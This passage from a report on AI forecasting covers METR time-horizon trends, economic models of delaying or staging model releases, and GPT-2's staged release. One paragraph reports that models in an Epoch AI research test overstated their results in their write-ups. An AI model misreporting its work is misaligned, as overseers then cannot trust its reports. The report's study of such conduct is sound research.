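4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's probability of success, p, to the human time, t: log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t. The constant α reflects how able the agent is, and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or t = 2^(α/β).

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human time is also closer to what a new hire would need than someone who knew the project. The agent succeeds on about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies by task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes,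 the model always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon is much shorter if the user wants reliability. With β at 0.6, a model that succeeds 50% of the time on two-hour tasks succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes. A company that wants to hand over work unchecked should use the 80% horizon or a stricter one. For an attacker who can keep trying, even the 50% horizon may understate what the model can help them do.

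Horizons have grown much longer. The figures below up to February 2026 come from Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the last figure, which comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
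|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week, on a new set of tasks |

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* left the long-run figure unchanged but estimated a doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. According to Faisal, the November update puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

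### Weaknesses of the measure

The human times are less reliable than they look. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for long tasks, which now matter most. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In the November set, most of the times are estimates.

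METR also ran short of tasks that the best models couldn't do. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. With so few hard tasks left, small choices in the analysis make a large difference to the estimates. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. GPT-5's horizon had risen by 55% in January, mainly because METR changed the tasks.

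Equal multiples of the time horizon don't always represent equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian used the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes people, instead of assuming a straight line as METR's formula does. They found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

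Different tasks give different horizons for the same model. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine-learning problems and a language model's estimates of how long they would take humans, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, and finds that horizons double every 4.8 months. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Under that condition, GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and horizons had doubled about once a year since 2019.

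The growth rate of METR's time horizons has held up better than the estimates for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all models equally doesn't change the growth rate, but one that grows with task length does. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could produce such an error.

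A developer can therefore trust METR's data more for deciding how often to test than for deciding at what time horizon, such as 40 hours, a model becomes dangerous.

### Past forecasts and what happened

People who forecast from these trends have erred in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

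Progress was then faster than a cautious forecast had predicted. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, guessed that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Extending the 2019 to 2025 trend would have given somewhat less than 20. By early March, after METR had measured Opus 4.6, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR's November figure, a working week, is about 40 hours, although the new tasks make the comparison inexact.

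Scores on a fixed exam are even harder to extrapolate. When Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Fable could use tools, which accounts for some of the difference. A score that can't exceed 100% must also level off eventually, even if the models keep improving, so its recent slope is little help in forecasting the years after that.

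The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the most detailed predictions and, unusually, has graded them. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025) described month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superhuman. They considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to 75%.

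In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them, but conceded that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, they calculated that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of this happening by November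 at less than 4%. They all now expect that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Before this update, even the forecaster who expected this soonest had put the chance of it happening before 2029 at only 50%.

When an observation has a 4% chance under a model, the model or the observation may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model, though they could not determine where it went wrong. They may be right, and several simpler extrapolations in the same post also point to 2027 or 2028. But the biggest piece of evidence is a heavily redacted METR report that outsiders can't fully check. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR thought AI had probably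 driven much of the gain but cited no decisive evidence.

### Work that a program can't score

Forecasts of automated research depend on whether progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to the rest of research. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works best in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result.

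Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the other part directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem. Their results are hard to interpret because they already knew of the method.

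Other tests gave similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes case studies in which agents took on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In one task from METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. One of the six was Fable 5.2, which scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam the same month.

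The investor and writer Ramez Naam estimates the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their companies. At 80% success, he finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR horizons from another index of capability, and because an 80% success rate is very hard to reach if employees sometimes set tasks that nobody could complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) also shows rapid improvement from the lower starting point. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

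This evidence is a good reason to doubt that a model with a week-long horizon can do a week of a researcher's job. It is less reassuring about hacking, because a program can check whether an attack worked, so companies can train models in that skill, or closely related ones, the same way they train them in programming. Abilities that depend on slow laboratory work or on judging which idea to pursue may lag well behind. Developers need separate forecasts for separate dangers, because a single date for "dangerous AI" would hide that difference.

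### How often to test

Even a rough growth rate is enough to work out how quickly a test result goes out of date. If a measure doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) between tests that are t months apart.

| Months between tests | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
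| 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times | 10 times |

With yearly tests, the horizon thus grows about as much between tests at the current rate as it would have in two years at the original rate. To keep growth between tests below a factor of g, a developer should test at least every d × log₂ g months, where d is the doubling time in months. For a limit of 50% growth (g = 1.5), that means testing every four months at the original rate and about every two months at the latest rate. Since nobody knows the current doubling time exactly, planning around the shorter estimates is safer.

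On METR's curve with β at 0.6, making a model's horizon 2.8 times as long would raise its success rate on a task from 10% to about 21%, which is less than a 2.8-fold increase. If the horizon doubled every four months, the success rate on that task would rise from 10% to about 40% in a year. A safety buffer has to be wide enough to cover this growth.

The time the test itself takes matters much less. METR's full evaluation usually needs at least one to two weeks, and METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, enough for five tasks (METR, 2026). At a four-month doubling, two weeks add only about 8% to the horizon, so finishing a test a few days sooner helps little. Skipping a model can leave a much larger gap, and when METR last updated its public list in May 2026, the list had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

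The formula also assumes steady growth, but capabilities rise in steps as new models are released. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate of the horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, a factor of 2.4. With a doubling time of four months, the formula gives a factor of 1.5 for that period. A developer that tests only on a fixed schedule could deploy such a model weeks before the next test was due, so it also needs to test each new model before anyone relies on it.

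## When it pays to wait, and when only use can teach

A developer that can't rule out serious harm from a new model can release it anyway, hold it back or let a small number of people use it first. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, starting with whether to build on wild land. They found that waiting has a value of its own if the decision is hard to undo and the decision-maker will know more later.

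### The irreversibility effect

The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and from a paper Claude Henry published the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it with a tract of land that its owner can develop now, in the next period or never. Nobody yet knows how much the wild land will be worth to people, but everyone will know by the next period. Because development is permanent, only an owner who waits can use that information to decide whether to build.

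A common shortcut is to replace each unknown benefit with its average and pick the option with the highest total. Fisher admits to having done this himself, along with generations of cost-benefit analysts. The shortcut undervalues waiting because it ignores the owner's chance to choose after hearing the news. Let θ stand for whatever is unknown, and let B₂(1, θ) and B₂(0, θ) be the second-period benefits of developed and wild land. For an owner who waits, the second period is worth

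E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] if the owner learns θ before choosing, and

max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]} if the owner has to choose without knowing it.

E means the average over the possible values of θ. Choosing after knowing θ is never worth less than choosing without knowing it, and the difference is the *option value* of waiting. Many economists call it *quasi-option value* to distinguish it from an older concept that depends on people's dislike of risk. Arrow and Fisher's version doesn't, so it matters even to someone who cares only about averages.

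The OECD lists three conditions for option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn. People who argue for caution about AI tend to stress the first two, but if no one learns anything during a delay, the risk is the same when it ends.

Developing the land is a yes-or-no choice, while a company can release an AI model to any number of people. Economists have disagreed about whether the prospect of learning still favours caution when a decision is a matter of degree and its benefits don't rise in proportion to its scale. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it usually does, and that the real exceptions are special cases of little practical importance. Earlier work had suggested that exceptions were common.

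### A worked example

Suppose a company has a finished AI model and two periods in which to use it. The model is benign with probability 0.9, in which case full release brings a benefit of 10 in each period. It is harmful with probability 0.1, in which case full release brings no benefit and causes irreversible damage of 100, once. A trial with a tenth of the users produces a tenth of the benefit or damage.

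| What the company does first | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model to everyone | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 | 8 |
| Waits, and time alone reveals the truth | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Waits, and learns nothing | Releasing later would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so it shelves the model | 0 |
| Runs a one-tenth trial that reveals the truth | (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10) + 0.9 × 10 | 8.9 |

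If the company will learn the truth just by waiting, then waiting is the best choice, because it gives up an expected benefit of 9 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 10. If the company would learn nothing by waiting, it is the worst choice in the table, and the company needs another way to find out.

The information is worth 9 to a company that has already decided to wait, because without it the company would end up with nothing. The ability to wait is worth only 1, because the company could have had 8 by releasing the model at once. Fisher treats these two amounts as equivalent, but they differ in this example. The smaller one better measures how much a company gains from holding a model back.

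A real trial may not reveal whether a model is safe. Let q be the chance that it does. If it doesn't, the company shelves the model, so the trial is worth 9q − 0.1, which beats immediate release only if q is above 0.9. Now suppose that a trial can never prove a model safe but catches a harmful one with probability q, and that the company releases every model that passes. This trial beats immediate release only if q is above 0.91. Few real trials are likely to be that good, for reasons given later.

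But the bar is this high only because immediate release looks fairly attractive. If the chance of harm is 20%, immediate release is worth −4, so the alternative to a trial is to shelve the model, and a trial is worthwhile whenever q is above 0.15. If the chance of harm is 5%, immediate release is worth 14, while waiting for certain knowledge is worth only 9.5. Those two choices are worth the same when the chance of harm is one in eleven. A company that estimates the chance of harm at 5% and a regulator that estimates it at 20% could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed on every other number.

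The example also assumes that a tenth of the users do a tenth of the damage. That is reasonable for bad medical advice, but a single malicious user might be enough to start an epidemic. If a small trial risked the full loss of 100, it would be worth −0.1 with perfect detection, which is worse than shelving the model. Who the company admits to such a trial matters more than how many.

### Learning as time passes

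In the example, the company learns everything at once or nothing at all. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a whole economy in which knowledge builds up gradually. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may be prone to a disaster, which would arrive at an unknown time and do damage in proportion to how advanced the technology had become. After a disaster, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the more confident people become that the technology is safe.

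An industry should switch when

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × (loss from being stuck)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is prone to disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman use a starting μ of 20%, a λ of 5% and an η of 50% as an illustration. With these values, an industry should at first switch only if its yearly gain exceeds 0.5% of what it would lose by being stuck. The industries with the least to lose switch first and others follow as μ falls, so adoption starts slowly and speeds up. It takes about 40 years to reach the whole economy if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

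If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption, even though it makes the technology better, because the damage grows too. If the yearly damage in an industry would exceed the yearly benefit by an amount equal to the industry's output, and future losses are discounted at 4% a year, as in the illustration, the total loss is about 71 times current output at the lower growth rate and 500 times at the higher one. The benefits of a safe technology also become enormous, but a short delay takes away only a small part of them.

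The 60-year figure should not be read as a recommendation for AI. Much of the difference arises because 3.8% is close to the 4% discount rate. The timetable is also long because learning is slow. With these numbers, twenty years without a disaster would lower μ from 20% only to about 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the numbers are. The more useful finding is that rapid progress can be a reason for slower adoption if it increases the possible damage as well as the benefits.

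Unregulated firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most vulnerable industries until the danger looks small enough.

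All of this assumes that people learn equally fast however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman made that assumption mostly for simplicity, but whether delay makes sense largely depends on it.

### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people learn about harms only by adopting AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it.

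Suppose, too, that people can stop using AI if it turns out to be harmful. In the worked example, a harmful model would then do damage of 50 per period until the company withdraws it. Full release is then worth 4 in the first period. It also reveals whether the model is harmful, which makes the second period worth 9, for a total of 13. Waiting is worth at most 9, so the company has no reason to delay.

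A company may want to choose full release even if it expects a loss at first. If the chance of harm is 25%, full release loses 5 on average in the first period, but what the company learns is worth 7.5 in the second.

Gans calls learning that needs no adoption *lab learning*. The table below gives his results for how the prospect of learning changes the best rate of adoption in the first period, compared with having no way to learn, in all four combinations. An optimist is someone who would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

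| How people find out about harm | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

If adoption is permanent and only use reveals the harm, a pessimist may still want some early use, because otherwise they would never adopt the technology or find out whether it was safe. This is a good argument for small trials of models that look dangerous, provided that a small trial does little damage.

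Lab learning works best when lab conditions match those outside, as they roughly do for drugs and building materials. It works badly when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a chatbot might discourage students by making assessment harder, or help them by giving each one a patient tutor. Gans doubts that lab research could show which effect would be larger in the long run.

Testing before release can reveal some of AI's harms, but others appear only once people use it. AISI could establish without a public release that Claude Mythos Preview was able to take over a simulated company network. No such test could have shown how millions of students would change their habits. Delaying release for more testing therefore makes much more sense for hacking risks than for effects on education.

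Gans also points out that countries can learn from one another's experience. Each then has a reason to let others go first, so the world as a whole may learn too little.

### Testing first, then deciding

A developer has the wrong incentives when deciding how large a trial should be. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer that bears only part of the harm it causes and is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. Such a developer releases some systems without a trial when they should have one, and tests others on too many people.

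Economists normally recommend a tax equal to the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax on actual damage works if everyone agrees about the risks. But an optimistic developer expects to pay very little, so the tax hardly affects its decisions. The regulator could instead charge in advance for the damage it expects, but it would have to adjust the charge for the developer's beliefs, which it can't observe. Developers would exaggerate their worries to pay less.

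A limit on the number of users avoids this problem. The regulator allows full release if the uncertainty is low. Otherwise it caps the number of people in the trial, looks at the results, and approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it. The best trial size depends on the expected future value of the information relative to the expected net harm from each extra user now. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because a developer that wants more users than the cap allows will stop at the cap.

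An earlier version by Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023) recommended mandatory trials together with liability for harm. The new version keeps the trials but replaces liability with regulatory approval.

When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their research, many people thought it implausible that a company would restrict a product to learn about its risks to society. The researchers now point to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026. The release shows that a company will sometimes run such a trial voluntarily, though by the researchers' reasoning the company probably won't choose the right size for the trial.

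Two of their assumptions may make trials look better than they are. They assume that a trial has no fixed cost, and that its first few users yield information so quickly that some trial is always worth running when the danger is high. In the worked example, by contrast, a trial that is unlikely to reveal anything can be worse than no trial.

They also assume that the developer can withdraw the system after the trial. If a release is irreversible, they let the regulator only allow or forbid it at the start. This is too simple for AI, because even if a small trial has permanent effects, its results can still inform the decision about a much larger release, as they do in Gans's calculations.

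### A speed limit that follows the evidence

A regulator may also be unable to tell how much a developer knows or how quickly it is learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, show that this can be dangerous when any harm would be sudden and extreme. Each year without a catastrophe makes the developer slightly more optimistic. It becomes confident enough to continue, but never confident enough that a regulator with the same information would agree. If the regulator relies on a simple tax, the possible losses are unlimited.

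A quota that the developer can't exceed guards against this. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that the quota need not hold up progress forever, since it can rise as the regulator itself becomes more confident about safety.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the idea to a technology that people learn about both by using it and as time passes. In each period the developer decides how far to scale up the technology, and can't reverse this later. The regulator caps the scale at the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, based on what it currently knows, and updates the cap as news arrives. A cap that stays level amounts to a pause. In the worked example, if waiting is enough to reveal whether the model is benign, the cap would be zero in the first period and would rise to full release in the second only if the model proved benign.

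Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this *adaptive speed limit* gives society the best worst-case guarantee. For any policy, one can imagine the developer that would leave society worst off, given what that developer secretly learns and how much it stands to gain. The speed limit makes this worst outcome as good as it can be. The proof has two main steps:

1. If the developer knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better than the regulator's own path. That sets an upper limit on what any policy can guarantee.
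2. A developer that goes more slowly than the cap must have a reason, such as private bad news or a wish to see what happens next. By assumption, the developer is at least as keen on taking the gamble as society is. If slowing down is good for the developer, it is therefore good for society too, and the outcome is no worse than the regulator's own path.

They also prove that, among policies with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to replace, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. If the regulator had a reason to replace the policy, a developer might push ahead in the hope of changing the rules.

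The guarantee protects society even if the regulator knows little about the developer, but it assumes that both start with the same probability that the technology is harmful. If that probability is badly wrong, the cap will be too. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026 they also thought that it might still be too early for any limit, and that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. A month later, OpenAI's audit revealed what its agents had done during testing. Amodei has proposed his own speed limit.

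Slowing down can help even when nobody learns anything, because it gives people time to prepare. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by letting a harmful technology become safe as defences improve. In the worked example with a 20% chance of harm, suppose one period is enough to build a safeguard that cuts the damage from 100 to 20. Waiting is then worth 4 even if the company learns nothing, while immediate release is worth −4.

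### Objections to precaution

The *precautionary principle* entered AI debates before any of these calculations, and it is much vaguer. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against damage that could be serious or irreversible. Stronger versions require anyone introducing a technology to show first that it is safe.

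Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from side effects, but people it would have saved may die. Similarly, holding back a model that is good at finding software flaws may leave those flaws for criminals to find.

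Sunstein's objection holds for any rule that considers only the risks of acting. Calculations of option value include the risks of both choices, and they can favour immediate release, as the worked example does at a 5% chance of harm. Sunstein later defended a narrower kind of precaution against catastrophic and irreversible harm, partly because of option value. His objection still applies to people who describe the dangers of releasing a model in detail but assume that withholding it has no downside.

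A related objection is that the benefits of AI are already visible while many of the harms remain speculative. Gans cites several studies in which AI made workers more productive, especially less experienced ones. He also cites evidence that caution can discourage innovation: patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a legal change threatened to extend manufacturers' liability. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that delaying may gradually reduce the benefits or mean missing an opportunity altogether.

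These losses belong in the calculation. In the worked example, they are the expected benefit of 9 that the company gives up by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman reply that a short delay removes little of the value of a technology that will keep improving for decades. That may be true for society as a whole, but some losses from delay, such as the death of a patient before a treatment arrives, are as irreversible as the harms that precaution is meant to prevent. A developer can reduce these losses by giving early access to the people with the most to gain, if they are also unlikely to misuse the model.

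Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objects that waiting doesn't teach enough. In an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, he accepted that the risks were real but said the only way to address them was to "ship product and learn". Gans's calculations largely support this for harms that depend on people's behaviour. But a company can release a product to a thousand people before it releases it to a hundred million. Altman's argument therefore supports letting some people use the model. It supports releasing the model to everyone only if small trials miss the harms that matter or if the company can easily stop those harms once they appear.

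Competition is a harder problem, because the calculations in this section mostly involve one developer and one regulator. If a rival is about to release an equally capable model, a company that waits gives up the benefits of release and prevents very little damage. This objection is strongest for companies in the middle of the field. A company months ahead of everyone else still decides when a new ability first becomes available, and waiting during those months gives defenders time to prepare. For other companies, competition is a reason to want a rule that also applies to their rivals.

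### How well the assumptions fit AI

Irreversibility is a matter of degree, a point made in the forum post on option value, and in AI it varies greatly from one harm to another. Publishing a model's weights is almost completely irreversible. A company can reverse the release of a model that runs on its own servers by switching it off, but it can't recover data that a user has already stolen with the model's help. Gans's case for faster adoption applies much better to a hosted chatbot that sometimes gives poor advice than to one that could help someone make a pathogen.

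The assumption that time without signs of harm is evidence of safety fits AI less well. It makes sense for a technology whose danger is unknown but fixed, whereas each new frontier model may be able to do more than the last. Confidence in AI as a whole should therefore grow more slowly than in Acemoglu and Lensman's calculations. But a good test can reveal a dangerous ability in weeks, so the delay for any particular model could be far shorter than the decades they calculate.

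Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage rises with capability. This is plausible for cyberattacks, since a better hacker can break into more systems, but it is more doubtful in general, because a more capable model may also be better at defence. They accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented misuse.

The probabilities are the most disputed part of the calculation. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention a survey of experts and forecasters on extreme risks from AI, in which the estimates at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by a factor of about 100. In the worked example, a change from 5% to 20% reversed the decision. A company can't use this kind of calculation to determine when to release a model if people disagree that much about the danger.

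It is easier to judge whether a delay would teach anything and whether a release could be undone than to predict a model's future capabilities. If testers can find a harm on their own, as with hacking ability, a company loses little by testing before release. If only use would reveal the harm and the company could quickly stop it, a small release that grows quickly makes more sense than a long wait. The hardest harms to manage are those that only use would reveal and nobody could undo. A small trial with carefully chosen users limits the damage, but it may miss the harm by leaving out the people who would have caused it.

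## How a staged release works

A developer can limit an initial release by admitting only a few users, offering everyone a weaker version of the model, leaving out some functions, or applying stricter safeguards to users it has not vetted. In 2019, OpenAI used the term *staged release* to mean publishing a series of larger and larger models. Companies now run most frontier models on their own servers, and the term covers almost any release that starts narrow and widens.

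### What a developer can limit

| What the developer limits | Narrow first stage | Wider later stage | What the narrow stage can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has access | A few vetted partners | Anyone with an account | How people use the model for real work |
| Strength of the model | A small version | The full version | How much more harm the next size could do |
| Functions | Chat only | Further training, tools, agent software | Whether the model's refusals hold before users get better ways round them |
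| Amount of use | A low cap on requests | A higher cap | What ordinary use looks like, so that odd use stands out |
| Safeguards | Blocking of whole subjects | Narrower blocking, exemptions for vetted users | Which of the blocked requests were harmless |
| Weights | Kept on the company's servers | Published for download | Whether people misuse the model while the company can still withdraw it |

A company can relax these limits at different speeds. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to everyone in June 2026, the same day it introduced its strictest safeguards so far. Some limits have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks because it wasn't sure it had enough computing capacity to meet demand.

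Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts release options into six levels, from most closed to most open. Only the developer can study a fully closed model, and outsiders may not know it exists. The second level is staged release. The third is a hosted model, which people use through an app or website. The fourth is a model with an *API*, a connection through which customers' own software sends requests. With an API, customers can do more research on the model and sometimes train it further, while the developer can still track and limit what they do. The fifth is a model whose weights people can download, which lets them study it much more thoroughly but also remove its filters. The sixth, a fully open release, adds the training data, code and documentation.

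Staged release fits awkwardly into this list because it is a way of moving between levels. GPT-2, for example, went through stages and is now downloadable. Across the whole range, the main trade-off is that making a model more open lets outsiders audit it better and rely less on a few rich companies, but gives the developer less control over the risks.

At several levels the developer can also choose its users individually. This works fairly well for a hosted model, because the developer can revoke anyone's access, though users may still share passwords. It works badly for downloads, because any approved researcher can pass on the file. In 2022 Stability AI gave people access to a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman points out that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes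 weeks, months or sometimes years, so a leak can end a stage long before anyone has learned much from it.

### What happens at a gate

A *gate* is the decision point between two stages. Whoever decides there can admit more people, wait, tighten the limits again or end the release. They may want to know whether anyone has misused the model, whether the safeguards have withstood attack, and whether people outside the company have had time to prepare. They also have to consider whether a rival will soon release something similar anyway. The gate is useful only if a bad answer to one of these questions could change the decision.

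In the two cases with the most public evidence, GPT-2 and Anthropic's Mythos models, each company set its own condition for wider release and judged for itself when it had been met. In August 2019, OpenAI planned to publish the largest GPT-2 model within a few months, but thought it plausible that a research partner's findings, or malicious use of the version already out, would change the plan. Anthropic made the public release of Mythos-level abilities conditional on first having safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's formal safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

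### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, which was remarkable in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse, so it published only the smallest of four versions and called this a "publication experiment". According to MIT Technology Review, the company didn't adopt the "staged release" plan until May.

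| Month in 2019 | Parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) | Share of full size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A paper describing GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four versions, for training detectors |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report and a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

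The larger versions of GPT-2 generally wrote better. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI wanted to use what it learned from the smaller versions to decide what to do with the larger ones. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the plan as an attempt to buy time, so that researchers could test for bias and society could prepare for misuse and get used to such models. But OpenAI published the weights at every step, so after each release it could control only the larger versions it had not yet released.

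Four universities and institutes studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before release, either under a non-commercial agreement or through a secure connection. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain first had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* story and picked out the most readable results. People found the 355-million-parameter version's text credible about 66% of the time and the two larger versions' text credible about 75% of the time, close to the score for real articles. Picking the best samples hid how good the ordinary ones were, so they ran a second study in which a program chose the samples. The average credibility scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full version.

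The last increase in size added 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the one before. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish the full model. This is the clearest example in the GPT-2 case of a stage providing evidence for the next decision, because the partners had measured something closely related to the feared harm on both the published and unpublished versions.

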